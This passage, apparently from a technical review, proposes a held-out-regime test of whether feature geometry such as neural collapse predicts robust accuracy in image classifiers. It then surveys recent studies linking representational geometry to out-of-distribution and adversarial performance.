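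The hardest test is to predict robust accuracy in a regime that the formula was not fitted on. The experimenters would fit a formula on 11 regimes, predict robust accuracy in the twelfth, and repeat this for each regime in turn. Geometry would count as useful only if it beat a formula based on clean accuracy alone. Su and colleagues found that TRADES networks had collapse measures about ten times as large as adversarially trained ones, so a TRADES network in the invented example would have an NC1 of about 7. The line fitted to the example's six networks predicts an impossible robust accuracy of 610% for it.

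Leaving out a single combination of settings would make the test too easy, because similar networks would remain in the data. The strictest test would leave out all four TRADES regimes together.

To test whether geometry also causes robustness, the experimenters would have to train otherwise identical models in each regime, varying only the strength of a penalty on geometry.

### How close recent studies come

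Parts of this design already exist. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on accuracy outside the training distribution. It measured the geometry of each class's features on ordinary images and used those measurements to forecast how networks would perform on images from a different distribution. Lower effective dimension and lower values of a related measure, which the paper calls utility, predicted worse performance across different architectures, optimisers and datasets. The paper then used this finding to predict which networks pretrained on ImageNet would transfer well. It did not try to predict accuracy under attack.

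*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) deals with the choice of layer more carefully than most. It relates accuracy on shifted data to the curvature and torsion of the features, computed from each image's nearest neighbours. Both measures remained predictive with 5, 10 or 15 neighbours, at different layers and with different ways of rescaling the features. The paper also repeats the analysis class by class and finds that no single class produced the overall correlation, though some difficult classes contributed much more than others.

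For adversarial attacks, Ismalej and colleagues come closest in design because they report both geometry and accuracy for networks tested on the same three attacks. But they tested only small MNIST networks, using single-step attacks and no image corruptions. They also trained only three seeds per combination, so a correlation among networks that differ only in seed would rest on three points.
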